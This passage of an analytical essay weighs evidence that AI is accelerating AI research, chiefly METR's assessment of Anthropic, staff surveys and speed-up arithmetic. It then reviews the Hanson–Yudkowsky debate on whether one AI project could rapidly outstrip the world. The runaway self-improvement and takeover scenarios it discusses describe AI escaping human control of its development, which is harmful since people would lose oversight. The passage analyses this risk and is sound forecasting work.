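If each doubling instead takes 10% longer than the one before, because improvements get harder to find, the eleventh takes more than ten months. The two cases are hard to tell apart at first, since the second doubling takes 3.6 months if progress is speeding up and 4.4 months if it is slowing down.

The best evidence of feedback so far is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November after an 11-week investigation. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own version of Epoch AI's index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup, and attributed most of the speedup to AI.

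Anthropic had already reported signs of feedback. In September it said that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February, though its own models made the ratings. In a public report in August, it had said that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic was less certain in the private version of that report, and that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that models from July had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, but agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

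Outsiders can't check much of this, and METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations. Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looks only at public models could see a single step up with Claude Mythos and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. The acceleration is clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. Epoch AI's figures, which cover all companies, have risen at a roughly constant rate since 2024, but they also leave out unreleased models. So progress may have sped up at Anthropic but not across the industry, or the public index may show the acceleration later.

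Staff surveys are weaker evidence. Anthropic employees with access to its most capable internal model thought they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. In an earlier review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticised a similar survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions, and noted that people find it hard to estimate such effects accurately. Even if 12 is right, research as a whole needn't be 12 times as fast. If half the work becomes 12 times as fast and the other half doesn't change, the total speed-up is

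1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5/12) ≈ 1.8.

The remaining half would then take up 92% of the time, and speeding up the first half further would bring almost no benefit.

OpenAI's results suggest that much of the work is still in that slower half. Its agents fail at more than half of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and the company describes people as central to AI development. McCandlish says AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own. But The Indian Express quotes METR as finding no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would stop further progress, and METR expects fully autonomous work to play a larger role soon.

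AI is probably speeding up AI research, at least at Anthropic, but a twofold speed-up does not by itself mean a runaway process has begun. If research sped up only once, a doubling time of eight months would fall to four and stay there. In a runaway process, each improvement in AI would shorten the next doubling. With only about a year of data from one company, nobody outside Anthropic can yet tell which is happening.

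### Hanson and Yudkowsky on method

In late 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated on the blog Overcoming Bias whether one AI project could improve its system fast enough to overtake the rest of the world. They disagreed partly because they had different views on how to forecast anything new.

Hanson wanted to rely on abstractions that had already worked in many other cases, such as economists' models of growth and of how innovations spread. He argued that a theory invented for a single future event can't be tested in advance, and that it is easy to convince yourself that such a theory is true. In his example, early humans could pull far ahead of chimpanzees because an improvement in human brains couldn't spread to another species. But human societies copy and trade with one another, so the gains from an innovation seldom stay with whoever had it first. Hanson therefore asked what would stop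 one AI project's innovations from spreading to the others.

Yudkowsky replied that an abstraction may fail when its underlying causes change. Economists had tested their models in a world where people's brains stayed much the same. A better computer mouse helps a researcher work faster, but he thought a better brain was a different kind of improvement, because it changes who is doing the research. He also thought people who compare something truly new with past cases end up arguing about which cases are similar, and that it was better to work out what causes progress and draw rough conclusions from that.

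So far, Hanson has been more accurate than Yudkowsky about competition. Yudkowsky took seriously the idea that a small team could build a system that would outstrip everyone else within days or weeks. Instead, AI has taken enormous amounts of money and computing power, several companies have stayed close in capability, and ideas have spread between them. Hanson's abstraction probably worked because it drew on many earlier innovations.

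His predictions of how and when AI would arrive were worse. In 2008 he praised Cyc, a project in which people entered common-sense facts into a computer by hand. Modern systems need vast knowledge, as he expected, but they acquire it with general learning methods. In 2012 he reported asking AI researchers how far their specialities had come towards human level in 20 years. They typically answered 5% to 10%, which implied another two to four centuries at the same pace. This estimate also relied on past experience instead of a new theory, and it now looks far too slow.

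Yudkowsky was right that feedback from AI into AI research would become important, and companies now measure it. But his causal model gave no reliable estimate of how strong the feedback would be or when it would start, and the twofold speed-up that METR reports came after years of gradual progress.

Hanson's question about what would stop innovations from spreading is also harder to answer now than it was in 2008. Anthropic keeps its most capable models inside the company for months before anyone else can use them, and it won't publish what is making its research faster. If those models start making discoveries that rivals can't copy in time, how innovations spread in the past will be a worse guide to the future.
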